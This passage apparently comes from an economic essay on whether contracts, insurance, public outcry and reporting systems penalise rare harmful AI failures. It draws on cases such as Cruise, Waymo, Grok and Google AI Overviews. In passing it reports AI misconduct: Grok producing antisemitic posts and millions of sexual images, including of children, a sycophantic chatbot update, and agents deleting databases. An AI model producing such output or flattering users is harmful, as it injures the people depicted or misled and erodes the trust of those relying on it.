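Customers can also pay for guaranteed capacity. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* charges $750 a day for a fixed allowance of 50,000 GPT-5.5 tokens a minute, with a 30-day minimum that comes to $22,500. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* keeps capacity available during peak demand. Microsoft sells a priority service with a target of 100 tokens a second for GPT-5.5 and reserves processing capacity for customers with predictable needs.

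All these tiers sell speed, capacity or availability. A customer who upgrades gets the same model, so a harmful answer would simply arrive sooner.

Businesses may still care about harmful answers. A supplier can count server errors automatically, but it can't easily count wrong answers, and it has little reason to promise something it can't measure. Businesses can buy better answers by choosing a better model. In Fast mode, GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol, and some customers presumably pay the difference because Astra makes fewer mistakes. But they can only judge models by the mistakes they see in a trial or in daily work, so they are mostly paying for average-case reliability.

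Buyers also seem to accept weak promises about failures they can easily see. Anthropic has stopped selling its Priority Tier and offers its standard service on a best-effort basis, according to its *Service tiers* page. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that Claude's API was available to businesses about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026, with roughly 20 hours of disruption. A 99.5% target would have allowed about 11 hours. The institute thinks poor availability may slow the use of AI in critical business systems, so customers may punish outages by buying less, even without contractual penalties.

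### Disclaimers and liability caps

Developers' standard contracts make the customer responsible for catching wrong answers. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers must judge whether Claude's answers suit their purpose and whether a person should review them. They must also warn their own users to check factual statements before relying on them. Anthropic provides the answers "as is" and does not guarantee that they are accurate or complete.

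OpenAI's May 2025 business contract had similar terms. It promised that its services would match their documentation in all important respects, but not that their answers would be accurate. Specialised products carry similar warnings. OpenAI tells doctors who use ChatGPT for Healthcare to always verify its information and not to rely mainly on it when making decisions about a patient.

These warnings are reasonable for answers that a professional can easily check. They do less to prevent one-in-a-million failures, because someone who has read thousands of good answers will probably stop checking carefully. Checking is also expensive. If an employee spent one minute on each of the bank's ten million monthly answers, the bank would need about 1,000 full-time staff to find ten failures.

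Both contracts also cap the developer's liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, although OpenAI's cap did not apply to gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. Under the cap, the bank could recover at most $1.2 million, and a small firm that pays $500 a month could recover at most $6,000. The most a developer can owe therefore depends on how much the customer spends, even though a small customer can suffer a huge loss. Anthropic's contract also excludes liability for lost profits and lost data, the main losses when an agent deletes a company's database.

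Outsiders never agreed to the caps, so the caps can't stop them from suing the developer. But a contract can shift the cost to the customer, as OpenAI's 2025 terms did by requiring customers to cover third-party claims related to their own applications. If an account holder had sued OpenAI over an answer from the bank's help line, the bank would generally have had to pay the damages, and the cap would not have limited how much it paid.

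This arrangement doesn't necessarily weaken the pressure for safety. In an earlier example, each failure cost the bank $100 and its account holders $900, so the bank would pay only $100 to prevent one. If account holders could recover their $900 from the bank, it would pay up to $1,000 to prevent a failure, and a developer with a safer chatbot could charge more. The bank's choice of supplier would pass the cost of failures on to the developer. This works only if account holders trace their losses to the help line and the bank can tell which chatbot is safer.

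Both companies do accept one uncertain and potentially large risk. They promise to defend business customers against claims that their services infringe copyright or other intellectual property, and neither applies its usual cap to this promise. Customers can't inspect a model's training data, so it makes sense for the developer to carry that risk. The same reasoning should apply to hidden faults in a model's behaviour, but no equivalent promise covers them. One difference is that a developer can fight a copyright claim with the same arguments for every customer, whereas the harm from a wrong answer depends on how each customer uses it.

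Large customers may negotiate better terms in private, so the published contracts could understate the biggest buyers' protection, but they are still a good guide to what most businesses get. Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), a law firm's advice to buyers, reports that suppliers of ready-made agents usually promise little beyond availability. It contrasts this with outsourcing, in which a contractor takes responsibility for its staff's work.

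### How a contract could price wrong answers

Faegre Drinker recommends that contracts for agents include measures such as error rates, accuracy and customer satisfaction. It also suggests that a supplier could run the agent and sell the finished work, making the supplier responsible for quality. Both ideas would help with common mistakes, but an accuracy target would do little about rare ones. If a supplier promised the bank 99.9% accuracy, the chatbot could give 10,000 wrong answers a month before the supplier owed anything. A failure rate of one in a million produces only ten a month, which would not breach the target.

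A payment for each failure would work better. If the developer paid $1,000 for every harmful answer the bank documented, ten failures a month would cost the developer $10,000, or 10% of the bank's monthly bill. Halving the failure rate would save it $5,000 a month on this customer alone. The two companies would have to agree on what counts as a harmful answer and who decides, which is probably one reason such terms are rare.

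Some suppliers do charge by results. Intercom sells Fin, an AI agent that answers questions from other businesses' customers. According to Stripe, which handles the billing, Fin costs 99 cents for each conversation it resolves, and it resolves more than a million a week. Intercom doesn't charge when Fin passes a conversation to a person under the business's rules, or when a technical error stops Fin from finishing a procedure. Intercom told Stripe that everyone at the company now concentrates on raising the share of conversations that Fin resolves. Intercom has reported an average of 67%.

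Intercom charges 99 cents for each resolved conversation, which gives it a real incentive to reduce failures that customers notice. But it counts a conversation as resolved if the person confirms that the answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. Someone who believes a wrong answer will usually leave, so Intercom gets paid for that answer, while it earns nothing for passing the question to a human.

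Correcting the mistake doesn't necessarily cancel the charge. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a discussion started by bosbeest, an Intercom employee explained that a business still pays if its staff reply after Fin does, unless the person Fin was helping had asked for more help. Intercom had previously told customers the opposite by mistake.

Even if someone spots a wrong answer and complains, Intercom loses only its 99-cent fee. For a failure that does $1,000 of harm, the fee is about 0.1% of the damage.

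Intercom also offers two guarantees. According to Intercom's *What is the Fin Guarantee?*, new customers who are dissatisfied can get back up to $1 million of what they spent on Fin in their first 90 days if they have used it in at least 250 paid conversations. Customers with more than 250,000 conversations a month can join a programme that pays them $1 million if Fin resolves fewer than 65% of conversations. This programme is open only in North America and Europe and has other conditions.

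The $1 million payment is large. A customer with 250,000 conversations a month, 65% of them resolved, would pay about $161,000 a month at the list price, so the payment equals about six months of fees. But it depends on the average resolution rate. If Fin gave a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 conversations, this customer would receive 25 a month. Even if none of those conversations counted as resolved, the rate would fall by only 0.01 percentage points.

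Customers can claim the refund after a single failure, since they don't have to give a reason. A business with 250,000 conversations a month would have about a 53% chance of encountering a one-in-a-million failure within 90 days, and could ask for its money back if it noticed. A business with only 250 conversations a month would have a chance of about one in 1,300. After 90 days, neither could claim a refund for a new failure.

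### Why insurers fear shared faults

Insurance could put a price on failures that suppliers refuse to cover. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay out when a model performs worse than the insurer initially expected. Such a policy could pay out if a chatbot's accuracy dropped from 95% to 85%. It might not pay out for the failures of a chatbot that has always failed once in a million interactions, because that chatbot would be performing as expected.

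Rarity alone does not make a loss hard to insure. House fires are rare, and insurers cover them by collecting a small premium from each of many owners. This works because fires mostly happen independently, which makes the total cost fairly predictable.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that use AI, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. In one case, the losses have separate causes. In the other, all the businesses use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a single fault harms them all. The table assumes that the insurer keeps enough money to survive the worst year in a hundred, and that investors expect an 8% return on that money.

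| | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims in a typical year | About $10 million | None |
| Claims in the worst year in a hundred | $12.4 million | $1 billion |
| Money needed in reserve | $2.4 million | $990 million |
| Yearly cost of that reserve per customer | $19 | $7,920 |
| Premium needed per customer | About $1,020 | About $8,920 |

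The average loss is the same in both cases, but the shared fault makes insurance almost nine times as expensive. Many businesses would refuse to pay $8,920 to cover an average loss of $1,000, so the insurer might not offer the policy.

The hypothetical chatbot's failures could fit either case. If they occur independently, the developer can expect 1,095,000 a year, and chance alone would rarely change that total by more than 0.2%. But if an update doubled the failure rate, every business using the chatbot would face twice as many failures at the same time.

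Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of an AI vision system on a production line. If the system is badly adjusted, it can approve a whole run of defective goods before anyone notices, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Insurers also have few past losses from which to estimate the risk.

A short claims record is consistent with a wide range of fair premiums. If an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for a year and none has a serious AI loss, it can be 95% confident only that each business's yearly chance of such a loss is below 0.3% (the rule of three). If a serious loss costs $10 million, the fair premium could be anything up to $30,000 per business.

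### The spread of AI exclusions

Until recently, many businesses had insurance against AI losses without asking for it. Ordinary liability policies didn't mention AI, so insurers paid for the harm it caused as they would for any other harm. Lyons calls this "silent AI". This coverage has started to disappear as insurers add AI exclusions, which are clauses that remove coverage for harm arising from AI.

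The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms on which most American insurers base their general liability policies. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, which it defines as systems that learn from data and can create content such as text, images or code. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of three of the exclusions.

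| Form | Policy it changes | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury covers wrongs such as defamation. If a company's chatbot falsely called someone a thief, either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 could remove the company's cover. If the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine, CG 40 47 could remove the cover but CG 40 48 would not. CG 35 08 applies to policies that cover harm from goods a business has sold or work it has finished.

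Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the three forms. She expects insurers to start using them soon. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies by November. Those policies matter for a bank or law firm because bad advice more often costs its clients money than injures them.

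The main argument against broad exclusions is that nobody can cleanly separate AI from the rest of a business. An engineer might use a chatbot to write part of a design, check it and then approve a bridge that later fails. The insurer could argue that the damage arose from generative AI, while the engineer's firm could blame ordinary human error. The firm might not learn whether it was insured until after a long court case.

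Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Doyle also pointed out that there had been very few claims. His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI often just changes an existing risk, and that it would be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. Marsh has an interest in keeping cover broad because brokers earn money by arranging insurance, but Studer's point about causes is hard to dispute.

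The small number of claims may understate losses, because businesses claim only for losses they know about, and rare AI failures often go unnoticed or get blamed on something else. Claims may also arrive late, because an injured person first has to identify the business responsible and sue it.

### Whether exclusions show that a risk has no price

The exclusions may show that the market can't price rare AI failures, since insurers specialize in pricing unlikely events and are asking to leave this risk out of their policies. Developers also disclaim accuracy, so a business whose AI causes serious harm may get no money from either its supplier or its insurer. If the business can't pay either, the victim bears the loss.

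Insurers may have to exclude a risk before they can sell cover for it separately, because nobody will buy a second policy for something the first one already covers. Lyons points out that this happened with cyberattacks. Twenty years ago, ordinary policies covered them, though insurers had never considered them when setting premiums. Insurers then added exclusions, and a booming market in separate cyber insurance followed.

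Silent cover didn't price AI failures properly. If two similar businesses pay the same premium, and one uses a chatbot that fails ten times as often, the insurer is in effect charging the safer business for the other's failures. An exclusion ends this subsidy. A business that has to pay for its own AI losses has more reason to choose a reliable system, but its victims are less likely to be fully compensated.

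The comparison with hacking has limits. A company usually finds out when criminals lock its computers and demand a ransom, and it then has a loss to claim. A harmful answer from an AI may leave no sign that anything went wrong. Cyber insurance also covers many of the policyholder's own costs, whereas much of the harm from AI may fall on people who have no policy and never make a claim. A separate market for AI insurance could therefore grow quickly by covering outages and deleted databases, without covering the harm from wrong medical advice.

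Exclusions fit both readings, so choosing between them requires other evidence. The most useful evidence would be premiums that depend on how often a system fails. At $1,000 per failure, the bank can expect losses of $120,000 a year with the better chatbot and $1.2 million with one that fails ten times as often. An insurer that knew this could charge the bank about $1.1 million a year less for using the better chatbot. That saving is almost as much as the bank pays for the chatbot, so the developer of the worse one would have to improve it or lose the sale. If insurers charge the same for both, their policies may compensate victims but give developers little reason to prevent failures.

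The wording of new policies and contracts would also help show whether rare failures are priced. Separate AI insurance prices them only if it pays for individual harmful answers and has limits high enough for serious harm. A policy that pays only when average accuracy falls does not cover them. The clearest signs of change in developers' contracts would be payments for each harmful answer, or liability caps that no longer depend on the customer's fees. If large customers already have such terms in private contracts, the case that rare failures go unpriced is weaker than it appears from the published ones.

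Claims data could show whether insurers' fear of shared faults is justified. If an insurer averages 100 AI claims a month and the claims are independent, it should usually receive between 80 and 120. If it receives almost none in most months and occasionally 1,000, many of the claims probably have a common cause. Insurers could check this by recording the model and version involved in each claim. Scattered claims would make separate cover affordable, while claims that cluster around one model would give insurers good reason to keep their exclusions or limit how many of its users they cover.

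## Whether public outcry punishes rare failures too little or too much

A developer whose contracts and insurance shield it from the cost of rare failures can still lose money when one becomes a scandal. About 1.1 million of the hypothetical chatbot's 300 million users encounter a failure each year. If 30 million people see a screenshot of a single bad answer, that is about 27 times as many people as encounter a failure themselves in a year.

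Outcry might therefore restore the missing penalty. Suppose each failure does $1,000 of harm and has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a scandal that costs the developer $1 billion. The expected penalty per failure is then $1,000, equal to the harm. The scandal works like damages multiplied to make up for victims who never sue. A developer that halves its failures also halves the number of scandals it can expect.

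The opposing claim is that the penalty from public outcry is unrelated to the harm a failure causes. The table shows what happens if the chance that a failure becomes a scandal depends on how likely people are to share news of it.

| Failure | Harm | Chance of a $1 billion scandal | Expected penalty | Priced share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd answer that people share as a joke | $1 | 1 in 1 million | $1,000 | 100,000% |
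| Failure with average harm | $1,000 | 1 in 1 million | $1,000 | 100% |
| Wrong drug dose that looks plausible | $10,000 | 1 in 100 million | $10 | 0.1% |

This developer would spend up to $1,000 to prevent a joke at its expense but only $10 to prevent a poisoning. Outcry would punish the joke too much and the poisoning too little, and the two errors would not cancel out.

### Why outcry can exceed the harm

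The psychologist Paul Slovic showed that people do not judge risks by expected deaths alone. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he reported that members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. People fear a hazard more if it seems uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, or if it is new and poorly understood. Slovic's example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which killed nobody at the time but imposed enormous costs on the whole nuclear industry.

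Driverless cars have several of these features, since they are new and pedestrians can't choose whether to share the road with them. A chatbot's wrong answer about a medicine has fewer, because the user chose to ask and the harm is scattered and familiar. Slovic's findings therefore suggest that outcry will be excessive for some AI failures, but not necessarily all.

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein explained how fear can grow without new evidence. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. When one person expresses alarm, others who know little about the subject treat that alarm as information and repeat it, which makes the danger easier to bring to mind. Some people with doubts keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Activists, companies and politicians can start such a cascade deliberately. Kuran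 and Sunstein accept that cascades can also draw attention to real dangers that officials have neglected.

People may also forgive machines less readily than they forgive humans. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their cash bonus. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues described the same events to different people, telling some that a person was responsible and others that a machine was. People tended to judge humans by their intentions and machines by the results, and they judged machines more harshly for accidents that caused physical harm.

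The evidence is mixed. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) studied reactions to crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more than the system.

A harsher response to machines can also be reasonable. A software fault that causes one driverless car to hit someone may be present in thousands of others, whereas a drunk driver's crash reveals little about other drivers. Slovic argued that a small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause great alarm because people take it as a warning of worse to come. Whether the alarm is excessive depends on whether the warning is accurate.

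### The end of Cruise's robotaxis

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but struck her. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and the company soon stopped driverless service nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

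This penalty looks far too large for one crash. Fortune reported in 2024 that Cruise had settled with the victim for between $8 million and $12 million, roughly a thousandth of what General Motors had invested in Cruise. A human driver also caused the first collision, but human driving in San Francisco faced no similar penalty.

But the crash wasn't the only reason for the penalty. The DMV said that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars and had not at first shown it footage of the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise found that employees had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted it, and that they had not mentioned the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators. This gave regulators reason to doubt Cruise's accounts of its other crashes.

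General Motors gave commercial reasons for its decision, including the cost of expanding the service and growing competition. Cruise was losing billions of dollars a year, so it might have closed even without the crash. Waymo, its main competitor, kept operating and expanded. If the public had panicked about driverless cars in general, Waymo would probably have suffered much more.

### California's freeway ban on Waymo

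Waymo has a better safety record. Over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, it reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an expected 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes instead of 1,020, a reduction of 82%. There were also 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than expected. In September Waymo called the data "unequivocal".

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways as an "imminent hazard" to public safety. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. Three of its cars had entered a closed construction area on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it. *Waymo Is Banned From California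 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that a clip of the second incident circulated widely.

Nobody was hurt in either incident. Someone who looked only at the 82% figure might conclude that California had punished an unusually safe driver because of a video. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that people expect robots to be better than humans, and that driverless cars will need to be "magnitudes safer" as their use expands.

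The stronger reply is that the ban addressed a real defect that the crash figures could not reveal. Waymo's human-driver benchmark excludes freeways, so it does not directly measure freeway safety. The data also stop in June, and a car that drives through a construction site without hitting anyone does not add to the crash count.

The defect had also persisted after an earlier repair. *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled the cars in June because they might enter closed freeway lanes. The DMV told KQED that the new incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that had followed similar incidents in May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

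Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so this was about one incident per 260,000 rides. Someone who took two rides a week could expect one about every 2,500 years. The rate per freeway ride was higher, but most customers would still never have noticed the problem. Road workers, who weren't customers, faced much of the danger.

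Whether the ban saved lives depends on Waymo's freeway mileage and the danger of each incursion, neither of which is public. A regulator would need both to compare the defect's death rate with that of human drivers. At the autumn rate, Waymo would have about 100 incursions a year. The defect would cause one death every ten years if one in 1,000 incursions killed a worker, or one a year if one in 100 did.

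The design of the penalty is easier to defend than its size. The ban did not cover city streets, so it preserved the safety gains Waymo had measured there. It will end when Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, which gives the company a direct reason to fix the fault. By the end of November, Waymo had dealt with a second fault, in how its cars responded to police hand signals, but it still had no final remedy for closed lanes. A boycott would have been tied much less closely to repairs, because customers who leave in anger may not return after the fault is fixed.

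### What happened to Grok

The best evidence that outcry can punish too little comes from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks on X, Musk's social network. xAI apologised and blamed a change to the system's instructions. About a week after the posts, the Pentagon chose xAI as one of four companies to develop military uses of AI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Each contract was worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon had probably settled most of the details earlier, but the scandal didn't stop it from going ahead.

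A larger scandal began in late December, when X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok had produced more than three million sexual images, including more than 23,000 of children, according to an article in the hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). The failure was not rare, and outcry should have been most effective here because the images were public and the victims could identify the product responsible.

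Use of Grok rose instead. Its American market share went from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026), using data from the research firm Apptopia. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) gives lower shares of 12% and 15.2%, apparently because it counts more chatbots. Both sets of figures show a rise of about a quarter.

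Kantrowitz (2026) notes that Grok downloads surged just as news of the images broke. Molla's *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings* describes the app's rise while critics were calling for its removal. Some people may have downloaded it to make such images, and others out of curiosity. An analyst told Reuters that promotion on X was probably the main reason for Grok's growth, so the app might have grown even faster without the scandal.

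Investors didn't visibly punish xAI either. In early January, as the scandal grew, the company announced that it had raised $20 billion. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it the following month in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion.

Grok's popularity did fall later. Downloads dropped to 8.3 million in April, nearly 60% below their January peak, according to Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead*. The July edition of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Grok's daily American users had fallen by 28.2% since April and that those leaving were casual users.

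The decline could be a delayed penalty, but its timing also suggests that some users may have left because they could no longer make the images. Bans and restrictions in several countries had led xAI to limit the image features. Those users would have been reacting to the partial repair of the failure rather than punishing the failure itself. The decline paused in August, when Apptopia recorded a 1.9% rise in daily users after xAI released a new model.

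Officials and courts applied more direct pressure. French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February in an investigation that covered illegal content, according to Lawfare. In August abuse victims filed a class action accusing xAI of training Grok on images of their abuse, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images*. But the problem outlasted xAI's promises, as IBTimes UK reported in June in *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

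At the end of August, the Pentagon, one of the world's largest buyers, added Grok to an AI service planned for more than three million staff and contractors, even though Grok had been through two major scandals. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had also meant to include Anthropic's Claude. It dropped that plan because Anthropic wanted contract terms that would stop the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons.

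Grok is an unusual case because its owner controls a social network that promotes it and has enough money to survive a loss of customers. It also had few subscribers to lose, since only 0.174% of the 260,000 Americans in a survey cited by Republic World paid for it. Even so, if three million sexual images didn't reduce demand at the time, a company in the same position has little reason to fear how customers will react to a failure that happens once in a million interactions.

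### Failures that make good posts

Outcry can punish only the failures that people hear about. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that the problems that surface on social media are those "amenable to virality". OpenAI's sycophantic update was one of these, because it affected all kinds of users and anyone could produce a funny or alarming example. Even a serious failure may never appear in a popular post if it affects only a small group.

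Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, show how a shareable failure can seem more common than it is. Soon after they launched in the United States in May 2024, people shared answers that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce and eating rocks. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, replied in *AI Overviews: About last week* that the company had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in seven million unique queries that produced an overview. She also said that some of the shared screenshots were fake.

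Google's published rate of content policy violations in AI Overviews is a rare example of a developer reporting failures with a denominator. But the main complaint was about bad advice, and the rate doesn't show how often AI Overviews gave it, because an answer can be wrong without violating a content policy. The rate also counts each unique query once, however many people ask it. If overviews appeared for a billion different queries a day, one violation per seven million would still mean about 143 a day.

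The outcry was still useful. Google reduced its reliance on satire and on forum posts that could mislead people, and tightened its rules for health questions. The advice about eating rocks had come from a satirical article, and treating satire as fact could also cause serious errors. Outcry over a minor, comic failure can therefore lead a developer to prevent a more serious one with the same cause, but it would not help prevent a wrong drug dose that had a different cause.

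Google suffered little lasting loss of users. It reported that AI Overviews had more than two billion monthly users by July 2025. Most people saw the overviews because they used Google's search engine, so avoiding them would have meant changing a habit. Users of separate chatbots could switch more easily, but few seem to compare products regularly. Apptopia found that 86% of Americans who used chatbot apps in the second quarter of 2026 used only one.

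### Share prices after accidents

Economists have measured the market's penalty for failures with event studies. They use the movement of the wider market to estimate how a company's shares would have moved on the days around an accident if it had not happened, and treat the difference between that estimate and the actual movement as the effect of the news. This effect includes everything investors expect the accident to cost the company, such as lost sales, damages and fines.

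Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman used this method in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985) to study recalls of cars and drugs from the late 1960s to the early 1980s. They found that shareholders lost much more than the direct cost of repairing or destroying the products. Competitors' shares fell too. These results seemed to show that markets punish defects severely, perhaps excessively.

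Three years later, George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls. They corrected problems in the original data, including the dates when investors learned of the recalls, and found little evidence that the recalls had significantly affected share prices. The disagreement shows how sensitive these studies are to the choice of events and dates. It also weakens the claim that the market punishes car makers heavily for defects.

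Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman (1988) studied fatal airline accidents between 1960 and 1985. After an accident, the airline's shares lost about 1% of their value on average, much less than the accident's total cost to society. An airline worth $500 million would lose $5 million in value after a crash that might kill 100 passengers. They found little or no fall in demand for the airline's flights before the government deregulated the industry in 1978. Passengers may have reacted more strongly afterwards, but there was less evidence for that period.

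Newspapers report nearly all air crashes, passengers dread them, and the victims include customers. If the average penalty for a crash still falls well short of the harm, publicity is unlikely to correct the market where failures get less attention.

Investors may have punished one famous AI failure too harshly. In February 2023, an advertisement for Bard, Google's first chatbot, included a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope. The shares of Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in value that day. The mistake did almost no harm, so if the loss was a penalty for it, the penalty was far too large. But Microsoft had announced an AI version of its Bing search engine the day before, and investors were probably also worried about competition in search, so we can't tell from this one event how much of the loss was due to the mistake.

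Until recently, researchers had few better opportunities because the leading AI developers were either private or belonged to companies with large businesses in other fields. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so researchers can now study a listed company that earns its money mainly from AI models. Before the listing, Apptopia cited a CNBC report that Anthropic would name public hostility to AI as a risk to its business.

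Small penalties will still be hard to detect. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press. If its shares typically move by 4% a day for unrelated reasons, a fall would need to be about 8%, or $140 billion, to stand out. If investors learned that Anthropic would have to pay for $1.1 billion of harm every year, the present value of that cost would be about $11 billion at an interest rate of 10%, or 0.6% of the company's value. Researchers would need more than 300 similar incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect that small.

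### What predicts the penalty

The amount of harm a failure causes is a poor guide to how much the company will lose. Cruise's service ended after a crash that injured one person, while Grok gained users as it produced millions of abusive images. These cases can't establish a general rule, partly because researchers and journalists notice only the failures that become famous. But studies of other industries suggest which features matter.

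The punishment for a failure can depend on whether the company was at fault. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989) separated air crashes that investigators blamed on the airline from those with other causes. Shares fell significantly only after crashes that were the airline's fault. Investors therefore don't punish all bad news alike, at least when a trusted investigator can determine the cause. Nobody investigates most chatbot failures this way, so careful and careless developers may be punished equally, or neither may be punished.

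The penalty also depends on whether the people harmed do business with the company. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) found that companies caught misreporting their finances lost more than seven times as much through damage to their reputation as through legal penalties. When Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) studied companies that broke environmental laws, the fall in share value was about the same size as the legal penalties, so damage to reputation added little or no loss. Investors and lenders stop trusting a company that deceives them, but customers seldom leave because a factory polluted somebody else's river. Like the people living beside that river, the women and children in Grok's images didn't have to be customers to be harmed.

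Regulators' power probably matters even more. Cruise and Waymo needed permits to put driverless cars on the road, so when a failure raised concern, the DMV could immediately restrict their business. Cruise's lack of openness made its penalty worse, and Waymo's failure to fix the construction-zone problem after the first warning made a second restriction easier to justify. In the United States, a general chatbot needs no comparable permit to answer questions about medicines.

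Public outcry is likely to bring a developer almost no penalty when its chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in what looks like ordinary advice, and a larger one when the chatbot gives a harmless answer about eating rocks. Theoverdose victim may never trace the harm to the chatbot, and a screenshot of the advice would not be funny.

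## Whether reporting systems can detect one-in-a-million harms

People who never connect an overdose with a chatbot won't sue, complain or post a screenshot. Drug regulators face a similar problem, since a medicine can seriously harm one patient in 10,000 without any doctor seeing enough cases to notice. Governments therefore collect reports of possible side effects from across the country and search them for patterns. Road-safety agencies do the same for faults in cars. A similar system for AI could give customers, courts and insurers evidence they now lack about rare failures.

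### How drug monitoring works

Companies test drugs on people before selling them, but the trials seldom include more than a few thousand patients. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2022) points out that trials can miss side effects that are rare or that affect only the kinds of patients the trials left out. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 74% chance of finding no cases. If the trial finds one case, researchers can't tell whether the drug caused it.

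Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely on adverse event reports, which record harm that followed a drug's use but don't prove that the drug caused it. In the United States, drug companies must pass reports of harm to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while doctors and patients report voluntarily.

Regulators then screen the reports statistically for harms that appear more often than expected with one product, a process called signal detection. A common method, the proportional reporting ratio, compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular event with the same share for other drugs.

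| | Reports that mention the event | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| All other drugs | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

The ratio here is 2% divided by 0.1%, or 20. If the drug's reports had mentioned the event at the same rate as the others, only one of the 1,000 would have mentioned it.

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) required at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4 for a signal. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the drug made no difference. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more in about one comparison in 20. In the example, the value is about 300.

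This test produced 481 signals in three years when applied to 15 new drugs in Britain. Of these, 70% were already known side effects, and 13% probably came from the illness the drug was treating. The other 17%, or about 82 signals, needed further investigation. The method therefore narrows down which suspected side effects to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a drug caused them.

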